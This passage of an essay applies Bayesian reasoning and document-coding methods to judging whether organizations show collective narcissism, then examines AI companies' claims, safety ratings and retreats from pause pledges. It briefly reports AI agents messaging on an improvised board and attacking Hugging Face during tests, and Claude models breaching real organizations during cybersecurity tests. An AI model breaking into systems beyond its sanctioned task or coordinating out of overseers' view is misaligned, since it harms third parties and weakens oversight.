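These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but a sign's weight still depends on the ratio between the two rates. For the uniqueness claim the ratio is 95 to 85, or about 1.1, and for the ignored warning it is 60 to 15, or 4. A common boast is weak evidence when it is present, though its absence is mildly reassuring.

The ratios also make it easy to combine signs, as long as the signs are independent. One multiplies the starting odds, which are 1 to 4 at a probability of 20 per cent, by each ratio in turn. Ten signs as weak as the uniqueness claim would multiply the odds by about 3 and raise the probability to 43 per cent. A single ignored warning would raise it further. Ten such weak signs are also rarely independent. The slogan, the flattering company history and the chairman's speech may all come from one person in the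 press office, and would then count for little more than one sign.

Warnings can also overlap. Two independent ignored warnings would bring the chance to 80 per cent. But if the same disorganized manager received both, the second adds much less, because a manager who lost the first would probably have lost the second too.

The conclusion depends heavily on the starting probability. If only 5 per cent of companies are narcissistic, the ignored warning raises the chance that the ferry company is to 17 per cent. If 40 per cent are, it raises the chance to 73 per cent. Two observers can therefore agree on every fact about the company and still disagree about whether it is narcissistic. They can find out why most quickly by comparing their starting probabilities.

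Of the 800 other companies, 120 ignored a warning, and some of those may have had directors who knew the truth and hid it to save money. Suppose this was true of 60, and that board minutes show the ferry company's directors believed their own story. If the directors of the narcissistic companies all believed theirs too, the observer can set those 60 aside. That leaves 120 narcissistic companies out of 180, or 67 per cent.

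Whether 50 per cent is enough depends on what the observer plans to do. It easily justifies a director commissioning an independent review of the steering reports, since the review costs little and may clear the company. A journalist would need a much higher probability before calling the company narcissistic in print, because half the companies with such a record would not deserve the label.

### Three errors that convict innocent organizations

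Suppose a critic accuses the ferry company of being unable to admit faults. The company denies it, and the critic says that is what a company in denial would do. If it had agreed, he would have taken that as a confession. By Bayes' rule, one reply can raise the probability of narcissism only if another possible reply would lower it. Since no reply would have lowered his estimate, the denial shouldn't have raised it. Companies that have done nothing wrong also deny accusations, probably more often than narcissistic ones do. If 90 per cent of narcissistic companies and 95 per cent of others would deny the charge, a denial lowers the chance that the company is narcissistic from 20 per cent to 19.

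The case of Telia, a Swedish telecommunications company, shows the difficulty of treating denial as a symptom. Prosecutors charged its former chief executive and two other senior officials over an alleged bribery scheme in Uzbekistan, and the company agreed to pay $965 million in a global settlement. In February 2019, a Swedish district court acquitted all three. The prosecutor had appealed when Schoultz and Flyghed described the case, and an acquittal doesn't establish that nobody paid a bribe. But an observer who had counted the executives' denials as a symptom in 2018 would have held against them their denials of charges on which they were later acquitted. A denial counts against a company when its own records contradict it, as the ferry company's log contradicted its spokesman.

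An easy way to detect this error is to ask the critic, before the company replies, which answer would improve his opinion of it. If he can't name one, he has already made up his mind.

Silence is ambiguous for a similar reason. Schoultz and Flyghed point out that people who regard an act as normal feel no need to excuse it. A company that offers no excuses may have nothing to excuse, or its managers may not have noticed that anything was wrong.

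Another mistake is to treat a suspect motive as proof that a claim is false. The ferry company calls itself the safest on the coast because that sells tickets, but it may still be the safest. Managers who blame the fog may have bonuses at stake and still be right. A suspect motive is a good reason to give the company's own word little weight, but the claim still has to be checked. *Did BP Atone for its Transgressions?*, a paper on the oil company's response to its 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico, similarly argues that researchers who study crises often end up editorializing because they judge a company's ethics by its presumed intentions instead of by how it actually communicated.

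A reviewer can find this error in a draft report by setting aside every sentence about what the company stands to gain. If the rest contains no collision figures, inspection results or maintenance records, the author has shown that the company had a reason to exaggerate, but not whether it did.

People who resigned in anger or work for competitors are often the only witnesses willing to talk, and they may know a lot. An engineer who left the ferry company after a quarrel can say which filing cabinet holds the steering reports. But she might describe managers as deaf to warnings whether or not they were. If such a witness would say this of 90 per cent of narcissistic companies and 60 per cent of others, her word raises the chance that the company is narcissistic from 20 per cent to only 27. If she produces a dated warning and the observer confirms that nobody acted on it, the chance rises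 to 50 per cent, whatever her feelings about the company.

An observer can avoid counting one complaint several times by tracing each allegation back to its origin. Six newspaper articles may all rely on the same engineer, and five former employees who meet every month to complain may have come to share one story. Published case studies need the same check. Duchon and Drake's account of Arthur Andersen, for example, rests on a single book. It also helps to interview people who left on good terms and people who left rival ferry companies. If the rivals' former engineers complain just as bitterly about ignored reports, the complaint may be about ferry companies in general, or about what it is like to be an engineer.

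### A coding procedure

An observer can judge more fairly by deciding what to count before reading about the case. The list should be short, perhaps five or six signs, each with a definition and a rule for when it is absent. "Ignores criticism" is too vague, but two people can separately check whether an organization "received a written safety warning, and within 90 days nobody with authority to act on it recorded a decision." Under this rule, a manager who considered the warning and rejected it with written reasons did not ignore it, even if he was wrong. The observer should also count all the warnings the organization received, because one that acted on 199 out of 200 is very different from one that lost the only warning it received.

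Trying out the definitions on other documents first will show which definitions are bad. Tessarolo and colleagues practised on ten letters from 2006 before coding those from 2002 and 2003.

Next, the observer picks comparison organizations of about the same size in the same business, and collects the same kinds of document from the same years for all of them. The observer can then see how often other companies show each sign, which the invented example simply assumed. The observer should choose these companies without looking at how they fared, so that hindsight doesn't bias the selection, and should use documents written before any scandal broke.

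Two people then code everything independently, without knowing which organization is under suspicion. Someone else prepares the documents by removing names, places and any mention of later events. This matters because of what Rosenzweig (2007) calls the halo effect, which is different from the NGO halo. People tend to think well of a company's less tangible qualities when it is making money, and badly of the same qualities when its results falter. A coder who knows that the ferry company later went bankrupt will find arrogance in a sentence that she would have called confident if it had prospered. Ideally the coders don't know the theory either, but one of the three coders in the Brazilian study was also one of its authors.

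Removing names doesn't always hide an organization's identity, since only one ferry company may have had a pier collision in 2019. After they finish coding, the coders should guess which organization was the suspect. If both guess correctly, the observer should report that and put less trust in their codes.

Coders will often agree by luck when a sign is very common, so their agreement should be corrected for chance. About 88 per cent of the Brazilian explanations were self-serving. Two coders who each ticked "self-serving" at random 88 per cent of the time would agree on 79 per cent of them (0.88 × 0.88 for the ones both ticked, plus 0.12 × 0.12 for the ones neither did). If the real coders agreed on 90 per cent, they would have gained only 11 of the 21 percentage points available above chance. This fraction, here about 0.5, is called Cohen's kappa. A value that low would mean that the coders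 often disagreed about the unusual cases, which are the interesting ones. Tessarolo and colleagues reported a reliability of 0.75, and most of their disagreements were about whether a phrase gave a cause at all. Coders can settle disagreements by discussion, as they did, but the observer should report the level of agreement from before the discussion.

Software may make companies easier to compare. Wang (2024), in *Heads I Win, Tails It’s Chance*, built a system based on a GPT language model to extract mutual fund managers' explanations of their results. Niu et al., in *Internal Credit and External Blame*, fine-tuned language models to analyse executives' answers about operations and supply chains on earnings calls. With these tools an observer could code hundreds of companies instead of six. A person should still check a sample by hand, and a model trained on news about a famous company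 may identify it from an anonymous text, as a human coder would.

A large comparison group is worth the trouble because a small one gives an imprecise estimate. Suppose the observer codes 40 other companies that received a documented warning, and six of them, or 15 per cent, ignored it. With so few companies, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 7 to 29 per cent. Even if the other numbers in the example were exactly right, the chance that the ferry company is narcissistic would be between 34 and 68 per cent, and the observer should report that range instead of 50 per cent.

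## Do AI companies' claims to be uniquely responsible show the signs?

AI companies are an awkward test case because some of their leaders say the technology could be extremely dangerous and build it anyway. They need a reason to do so, and part of it is usually a claim about their own company.

Anthropic has published *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the values it wants its AI system Claude to have. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) call the company's decision to build AI "a calculated bet". They argue that if powerful AI is coming regardless, "safety-focused labs" should be at the frontier, among the companies with the most capable systems, rather than leave it to developers who care less about safety.

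OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, argues similarly in its charter. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI writes that it "must be on the cutting edge" to achieve its mission, because advocating good policy and safety would not be enough.

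### Three claims that sound alike

Critics tend to hear such passages as a single boast, but a company that talks like this may be claiming any of three things.

An AI company that calls itself uniquely responsible may be claiming to be more careful than its rivals. An outside ranking can support or undermine this comparative claim. The company may instead be claiming that AI will turn out better because it is at the frontier. This counterfactual claim compares the real world with one in which the company doesn't exist. Or it may be claiming that nobody else can be trusted with the technology. This exclusive claim is the closest to collective narcissism, and one trustworthy rival would be enough to refute it.

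Askell and colleagues make the counterfactual claim openly. They imply the comparative claim, because their bet makes sense only if some developers are "less focused on safety," though they don't name any. They don't make the exclusive claim, since they write of safety-focused labs in the plural.

### How a company could help without being the best

The best argument for the counterfactual claim comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) described the company's aim as a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argued that a company that takes a precaution and still succeeds shows its rivals that they can do the same, and they can copy its published methods. Recruitment adds pressure, because when candidates join Anthropic over a responsible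 practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so.

This argument doesn't require Anthropic to be unusually careful. Suppose a company of average caution invents a good test for whether a model can help people make biological weapons, and four rivals adopt it. The industry is safer because the company exists, even if two of the rivals are more careful in every other way.

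The same reasoning shows how a careful company could do harm. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe would be 10 per cent without the company. Other companies copy its precautions, which lowers the chance by 3 points, but its competition makes everyone hurry, which adds 2. The risk falls to 9 per cent. If the hurry adds 4 points instead, the risk rises to 11 per cent, even though the company's staff behaved the same way. Nobody knows the real numbers. Amodei accepts that both effects exist, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

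There is some evidence that other companies have copied Anthropic. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2026) writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that governments in California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require something similar. Anthropic is judging its own influence here, but in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic who blogs as thezvi, also gives it credit for the other companies' frameworks.

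A second case came in September 2026, when Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. Altman may already have been considering a similar step, since The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he said slowing down had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks.

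The evidence on hurrying is thinner. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This finding covers only Anthropic's own pace, and testing the counterfactual claim would require knowing how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals.

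In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic leads others into a race for superintelligence while leading them in the race to the top, and that the "top" is still woefully inadequate. He also notes that Amodei admits in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. So the race-to-the-top argument supports being near the front better than being first.

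The main danger of the counterfactual claim is that it can excuse almost anything that keeps the company at the frontier. Askell and colleagues write that Claude is central to Anthropic's commercial success and that this success is central to the mission. OpenAI's leaders reason similarly. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, writes that a belief in universal prosperity drives some things OpenAI does that may look weird, such as buying huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small. The Decoder described his principles as also serving to justify business decisions.

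Both companies may be sincere, but their mission and their financial interests seldom conflict, so they rarely have to find out which motive is stronger. Decisions in which the two do conflict are more informative. Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue or part of its lead many times. A possible example is its decision in April 2026 to release its Mythos model only to a handful of trusted organizations, because the model could expose weaknesses in software. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it has to give something up, sometimes doesn't, and at other times is forced to act by circumstances.

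### Has any company said that only it can be trusted?

None of these documents contains the claim that one company is uniquely responsible, and several passages contradict it. Altman writes that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone." Amodei wants governments to require other frontier companies to admit evaluators too, which would be pointless if only Anthropic could be trusted. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that nobody should rely on big technology companies' self-regulation as a complete solution.

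In June 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed this. Huang had a commercial reason to dislike Amodei, who supports limits on selling advanced chips to China, but that doesn't make the accusation false. However, Huang was giving his interpretation of Amodei's beliefs, and Amodei's published essays suggest he believes otherwise.

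Later accusations are about motives. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took *We Must Pace the Frontier* for marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times saw it as an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies". Amodei writes that people accuse Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to suit the companies it is supposed to restrain.

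The critics could make a stronger case by looking at what the companies' proposals would do. A company can act on the claim that it is uniquely responsible without stating it, for example by lobbying for rules that only it can meet. Amodei's proposals would bind Anthropic as well, and he applied his proposal on evaluators to Anthropic first. But he also wants to limit how fast companies improve their models, which could protect those already ahead. Alberto, who takes Amodei's worries at face value, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress at the frontier.

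OpenAI's charter offers a good test of whether the company sees itself as uniquely responsible. It promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first, which would typically mean a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This is a remarkable promise for a company, and it was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. But OpenAI decides which projects qualify. If it never finds a rival safety-conscious enough, the promise amounts in practice to a claim that only OpenAI is responsible enough to build AGI. Its leaders could settle whether they believe that by naming the rivals that would qualify today.

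### Uniqueness and the ratings

The latest independent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public information and what the companies told them. These are the grades of the five large American companies:

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
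|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall score (out of 4.3) | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |

Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral all scored below 0.9.

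No weighting of these grades puts a rival ahead of Anthropic, because no company has a better letter grade in any area. Counting only risk assessment would produce a three-way tie, and counting only existential safety would put Anthropic level with OpenAI. So if Anthropic's staff say that their company is more responsible than its rivals, their criterion discrepancy on this index is zero.

The margin is small, though. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are within 0.65 points of one another, less than the 0.69 between Google DeepMind and Meta. Based on these scores, it is much more reasonable to call the top company the first of three similar ones than to call it unlike the others.

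They also don't show that Anthropic is responsible in absolute terms. Its overall grade is a C+, and its grade for existential safety, the risk its leaders talk about most, is a D+. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, the reviewers found the industry's efforts in this area "entirely inadequate".

The measure has biases. Ten of the 37 indicators are about sharing information, so a careful company that publishes little would do badly. Four companies, including xAI, didn't answer the institute's survey. The institute also campaigns, and in 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Since Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, the institute has no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, which makes Anthropic's first place more believable.

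Mistral came last and told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download. This could be a fair objection or a defensive one. Mistral could show it was fair by naming a measure that would suit its approach and then accepting the result.

The military use of AI shows how much a rating depends on the raters' values. The reviewers criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements". Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, writes that press reports linked its technology to an American strike that killed around 120 girls at a school in Iran. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that even such a use would not violate the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. The reviewers thought the company too willing to help the military, while the Pentagon,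 which had banned it over disagreements about AI safety, evidently found it too difficult. Amodei's answer is more revealing than either judgment, because he defended the company's rule before he knew how the system had been used.

### Rationalization and the pledge to pause

Anthropic built its 2023 policy on if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable of helping people make biological weapons, the company would have to add stricter safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the policy came with a commitment to pause development. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

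Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring the policy:

1. Its tests could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish.
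2. Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
3. One company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND that calls the highest standard of security for AI models "currently not possible".

These difficulties are real, but none of them explains why the company should give up a pledge to pause. The third points toward keeping the pledge, because a promise to stop until the safeguards are ready matters most when the safeguards are out of reach. The case for dropping it also needs the counterfactual claim that a company that stops alone only leaves the frontier to others. That claim may be true, but then it is the real reason, and Anthropic's announcement should have argued for it. The announcement never uses the word "pause". Anthropic writes of choosing "more realistic unilateral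 commitments", a phrase about as mild as General Electric's "accounting issues".

Anthropic says it recognized in 2023 that some later safeguards would probably be too hard for one company alone, and earlier versions of its policy left room to revise commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. If so, the company did not invent its reasons in 2026. Yet some outsiders say that Anthropic's employees had repeatedly told them the policy was binding. Both accounts can be true if the written policy committed the company to less than employees said it did. Employees who believed what they said may then have overrated how firmly their company had bound itself.

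Other facts count in Anthropic's favour. It announced the change itself and described at some length what had failed. By its own account, it changed the rule before its models reached the higher levels, so it did not break the old rule first. It said plainly that its new goals are not hard commitments, though it promised to grade its progress towards them in public. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has given up on barriers to releasing models and now relies on arguments that seem reasonable to the company. That seems a fair description of what was lost.

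Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Because the four highest-ranked companies all did this, it can't distinguish a narcissistic company from its peers. It does weaken the case for the race to the top, because companies may copy one another's retreats as well as their precautions.

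OpenAI has revised its promises too. Fortune (2026) reviewed the mission statements in its filings, which in 2016 and 2017 said the company wanted to help the world build safe AI, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told the magazine that the current missions of OpenAI's foundation and of its business don't explicitly mention safety, which will make it hard to hold their boards accountable for it. Safety is still prominent in the charter on OpenAI's website, but a charter is easier to ignore there than a mission in a filing. In *Our principles*, Altman reserves the right to change course and promises to be open about when, how and why.

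### Blaming others

Anthropic's announcement also makes self-serving attributions easy to count, because the company sorted its results into successes and disappointments. It lists three successes: the policy pushed it to build stronger safeguards, those safeguards proved practicable, and other companies adopted similar standards. It credits its own policy or work for all three. It lists two disappointments: a lack of agreement about risk, which it blames mainly on an immature science of evaluation, and a lack of government action, which it blames on politics.

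This is roughly what any company would write, judging by the Brazilian shareholder letters. Anthropic also took part of the blame for the first disappointment when it admitted that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected.

In July 2026 Amodei had a good opportunity to blame a rival. A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* says it would be a mistake to dismiss this as one company's failure, because similar though less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. This suited Amodei's argument that the whole industry should slow down, but a leader who mainly wanted to look better than OpenAI would have left Anthropic out.

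### Denial and admission

Amodei was referring to incidents Anthropic had disclosed at the end of July. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that the models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

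These are specific admissions of embarrassing facts, which is the opposite of denial. The remaining doubt is about timing, because Anthropic spoke about two weeks after Hugging Face had made its own attack public. If people at Anthropic had known about the breaches since April, they kept quiet for three months and spoke only when another company's scandal made silence risky. If they discovered the breaches in July by checking old tests, they were prompt. The company's internal messages would show which it was.

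OpenAI missed a warning. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, says that an OpenAI team noticed as early as May that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages on an improvised board, but did not understand what this meant. When the agents' activity crashed the service they were using, OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the board. The agents later carried out more than 17,000 actions against Hugging Face over a weekend. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had announced the attack four days earlier.

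This resembles Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster more than Schwartz's. The team saw something odd and carried on, and nothing in the campaign group's account suggests that anyone resisted the warning because it reflected badly on OpenAI. Afterwards, OpenAI published its report and METR published its own investigation. To show that the company was defending its self-image, one would need evidence that somebody explained the message board in May and that a manager didn't want to hear it.

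General confessions deserve much less credit than specific ones. Amodei writes that Anthropic has "made many mistakes" but that its record validates the overall strategy, and he doesn't name any of the mistakes in that passage. Altman writes that OpenAI won't get everything right. The only past misjudgement he describes is that OpenAI once worried too much about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, and he adds that this led it to discover one of its most important strategies. It is easy to admit to excessive caution that led to a useful discovery. Askell and colleagues go further and say that parts of their thinking may later look "deeply wrong", but nobody can check that yet.

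### Openness to outside checks

Anthropic has opened itself to outside criticism. In October 2026 it gave six METR researchers computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), employees may talk to the researchers as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged matters and model architecture. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

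Giving METR employee-level access responds to a real complaint. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* mentions concerns that leading companies could influence supposedly independent reviews by restricting what reviewers see and publish. The access also goes beyond Anthropic's February policy, which required outside review of its risk reports only in certain circumstances and did not yet require it for the models of the time.

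The arrangement has limits. METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom, and organizations at the lowest of the three levels of access still need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic compares the scheme to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replies that banks get whole teams of examiners, and that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He doesn't mention that banks also can't choose or dismiss their examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR. Mowshowitz thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has delivered the full employee-like access they promised, mainly because they have intellectual property to hide.

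METR's report of 5 November was an early test, though it came from a separate project that had begun before the six researchers moved in. It found that Anthropic's development had sped up, which was inconvenient because the company's chief executive had just called on the industry to slow down. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also wrote, "We redacted a lot", and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said details of what drives the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. The second reason, which concerns safety, may be sound, but a company can use it to hide almost anything, so the evaluators' opinion of each redaction matters a great deal.

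Amodei had conceded the general problem in September, when he said of Anthropic's long safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

The same problem affects measures of progress. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research, up from under 1 per cent in February. It acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings. A model might overrate work by a copy of itself, or apply its makers' idea of what leading means. METR's finding supports the view that research is speeding up but doesn't confirm the 26 per cent, and McCandlish says it is hard to tell how much of the speed-up is due to AI. The company could ask outside researchers to rate a random sample of the same tasks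 without seeing the model's ratings, and publish how often the two sets of ratings agree.

### Staff who leave

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that several safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned within a week in February 2026 and warned the public about risks. According to Alberto, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September helped make safety a mainstream concern. NDTV reported that Coxon had warned that AI could kill everyone and had left before his shares in the company vested. He probably believed the warning, since he gave up money to make it.

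These departures are harder to interpret as evidence about the companies' self-image. A warning that AI may kill everyone is a judgement about the technology, and Anthropic's leaders say something similar. The departures would suggest narcissism if those who left had raised the problem internally and colleagues had treated this as disloyalty. Schwartz thought that realists leave decaying organizations, but people also leave healthy ones, and these people left two rival companies in the same week.

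Nearly all the evidence so far comes from leaders, official documents and critics, so it can't replace a survey of ordinary employees at several AI companies.

### A finding for each sign

The confidence in the last column refers to the finding beside it.

| Claim or sign | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| "We are more careful than rivals" | True of Anthropic on the 2026 index, by a small margin and with poor marks for existential safety | Moderate, since it rests on one index |
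| "Our being at the frontier makes AI safer" | Unproven. Rivals have copied some precautions, but nobody has measured how much the competition speeds them up | Low in either direction |
| "Only we can be trusted" | Critics attribute it to Anthropic, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI makes it in the documents discussed here | High for the documents, none for private beliefs |
| Rationalization | Present in Anthropic's reasons for dropping the pledge to pause and in OpenAI's defence of its spending | Moderate that it occurred, low that it reflects an inflated self-image, since the leading companies all retreated |
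| Blaming others | Ordinary in Anthropic's announcement, and Amodei passed up a chance to blame OpenAI | Low, because there are so few explanations to count |
| Denial | Anthropic and OpenAI both admitted serious incidents, and OpenAI's missed warning looks like a failure to notice | Moderate for the admissions, low for when people first knew |
| Openness to checks | Anthropic has let in critics who can publish against its wishes, but it still controls the redactions | Moderate |
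| Departures | Public and sometimes costly, but mostly about the dangers of AI | Low |

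## Warning signs to watch, and what might correct the fault

Findings about an organization go out of date. Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted less than two and a half years, and a company that admits its incidents this year may have different managers next year. Employees, board members and outsiders who want to keep watching need to know in advance which events to record.

### Eight signs to record

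| Sign | Event that counts | Who can see it | Innocent explanation | What would rule that out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings dropped | Ninety days after a written warning, nobody with authority has recorded a decision | The employee who sent it, an auditor | Someone fixed the problem without writing it down | The problem is still there |
| Commitments rewritten | Leaders loosen a promise soon after it first costs them something | The board, an outsider who kept the old text | The promise was badly drafted | Nobody mentioned the drafting before the promise became costly |
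| Failures traced to outsiders | A year of internal reviews names no decision that people inside got wrong | The board, an auditor | Outsiders really were at fault | A rival in the same conditions avoided the failures |
| Critics judged by motive | A reply discusses the critic's interests and none of the critic's facts | Employees, the critic | Someone had already answered the facts | Nobody can produce the earlier answer |
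| Rivals' work never adopted | Staff look at a rival's better method and keep their own without a trial | Technical staff, an outside specialist | The method wouldn't work here | A very similar organization uses it successfully |
| Exceptions for the mission | A manager waives a rule and gives the mission as the reason | Employees, an auditor | Following the rule would have done harm that day | The exception has no end date, or keeps coming back |
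| Poor ratings left out | Publicity quotes a good rating and omits a bad one from the same rater | Anyone | The rater withdrew the bad rating | The rating still stands |
| No condition for being wrong | Leaders, asked in writing, name no result that would change their minds | The board, a journalist | Nobody had asked before, and they need time | They still name none three months later |

Most companies blame outsiders and advertise their best ratings, so those rows deserve little weight on their own. Dropped warnings deserve the most weight, but they are hard to see from outside. An outsider can partly make up for this by asking how many written warnings the organization received last year and how many got a recorded answer. A refusal to answer is weak evidence, since lawyers often advise silence.

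The observer should also record the opposite of each event, such as a warning that someone acted on or a method borrowed from a competitor. A list of faults alone will grow in any organization, and faster in a large one.

### A year's log

Suppose an engineer at the well charity starts a log in January. She borrows the invented figures from the ferry company example, which assume that one organization in five is narcissistic and that 60 per cent of narcissistic organizations would ignore a given warning, compared with 15 per cent of the others. She decides in advance to take the matter to the trustees if her estimate of the probability that the charity is narcissistic passes 50 per cent.

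| Date | Entry | Chance that the charity is narcissistic |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January | I warned the fundraising director in writing that the annual report counts 90 dry wells as working. | 20% |
| 2 March | I warned the operations manager that the northern depot had no pump seals. He ordered some the same week. | 11% |
| 14 April | Ninety days after my January warning, nobody has recorded a decision. The new draft still says 400 wells. | 32% |
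| 6 May | The newsletter quotes a donors' magazine on our efficiency and omits its low mark for transparency. | 32% |
| 10 June | I warned the programme director in writing that women in five villages find the new pumps too heavy. | 32% |
| 22 July | The programme director skipped final inspections at six wells because "families can't wait". The exception ends on 30 September. | 32% |
| 8 September | Ninety days after my June warning, nobody has recorded a decision. Two of the villages say nobody has come. | 65% |
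| 30 September | Inspectors have now visited all six wells. | 65% |

Each ignored warning multiplies the odds by 4, and the prompt order of pump seals multiplies them by 0.40 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.47. She doesn't adjust the estimate for the newsletter, because ordinary charities do the same, or for the skipped inspections, because the exception had an end date that the inspectors kept to.

The log justifies going to the trustees on 8 September. If she had forgotten to record the pump seals, her estimate would have been 80 per cent. But if the same overworked assistant lost both letters, her estimate should still be near 32 per cent.

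She reported each fault when she found it, so only her report of the pattern waited until September. A danger to life doesn't belong in a log like this. If she had found arsenic in a well, she should have reported it that day to someone who could close the well, and gone over that person's head if it stayed open.

When she speaks to the trustees, she would do best to leave out the word "narcissistic" and the percentages, which rest on invented rates. She can give them the two letters and their dates, and ask how many other warnings went unanswered. She should also be careful about whom she confides in. *Their own worst enemy?* (Biddlestone, Cichocka and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 174 people about their workplace teams in Britain. Those who scored higher on collective narcissism were more willing to conspire against their co-workers. The link was modest (a correlation of 0.24 across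 all the paper's studies) and concerned intentions rather than actions, but it is a reason to stick to facts that someone else can check.

Suppose the trustees find that the charity received 41 written warnings that year and recorded a decision on all but four. That is a lower share of dropped warnings than the 15 per cent she assumed for ordinary organizations, and would normally clear the charity. But if all four concerned villagers' complaints or claims to donors, and none concerned vehicles or spare parts, then people at the charity handle bad news well except when it calls their own goodness into question, and her letters were worth sending.

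### Talking about who we are

The fault is easier to find than to cure. In *Organizational Identity and Learning*, Brown and Starkey (2000) argue that heavy defences stop organizations from learning. They propose that people examine those defences and openly discuss what the organization might become.

At the well charity, such a discussion might start by asking what the staff would do if the district government began to supply piped water. Staff who see themselves as well-diggers will find reasons why the pipes won't work, but if they see their job as helping villages get water, they can hand over their maps and move on. If the discussion works, it's because it gives them a self-image that the bad news doesn't threaten.

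Gioia, Schultz and Corley (2000), in *Organizational identity, image, and adaptive instability*, give some reason for optimism. They argue that an organization's identity is fairly fluid because it changes with outsiders' image of the organization, and that this instability helps organizations to change. If they are right, members can revise that identity without losing it. But both articles are theoretical, and *Learning to innovate*, a later conference paper that draws on Brown and Starkey, says that current theory doesn't explain how people and organizations overcome the processes that protect identity. So the remedy is only a proposal, and its weakness is that defensive people would have to run the discussion.

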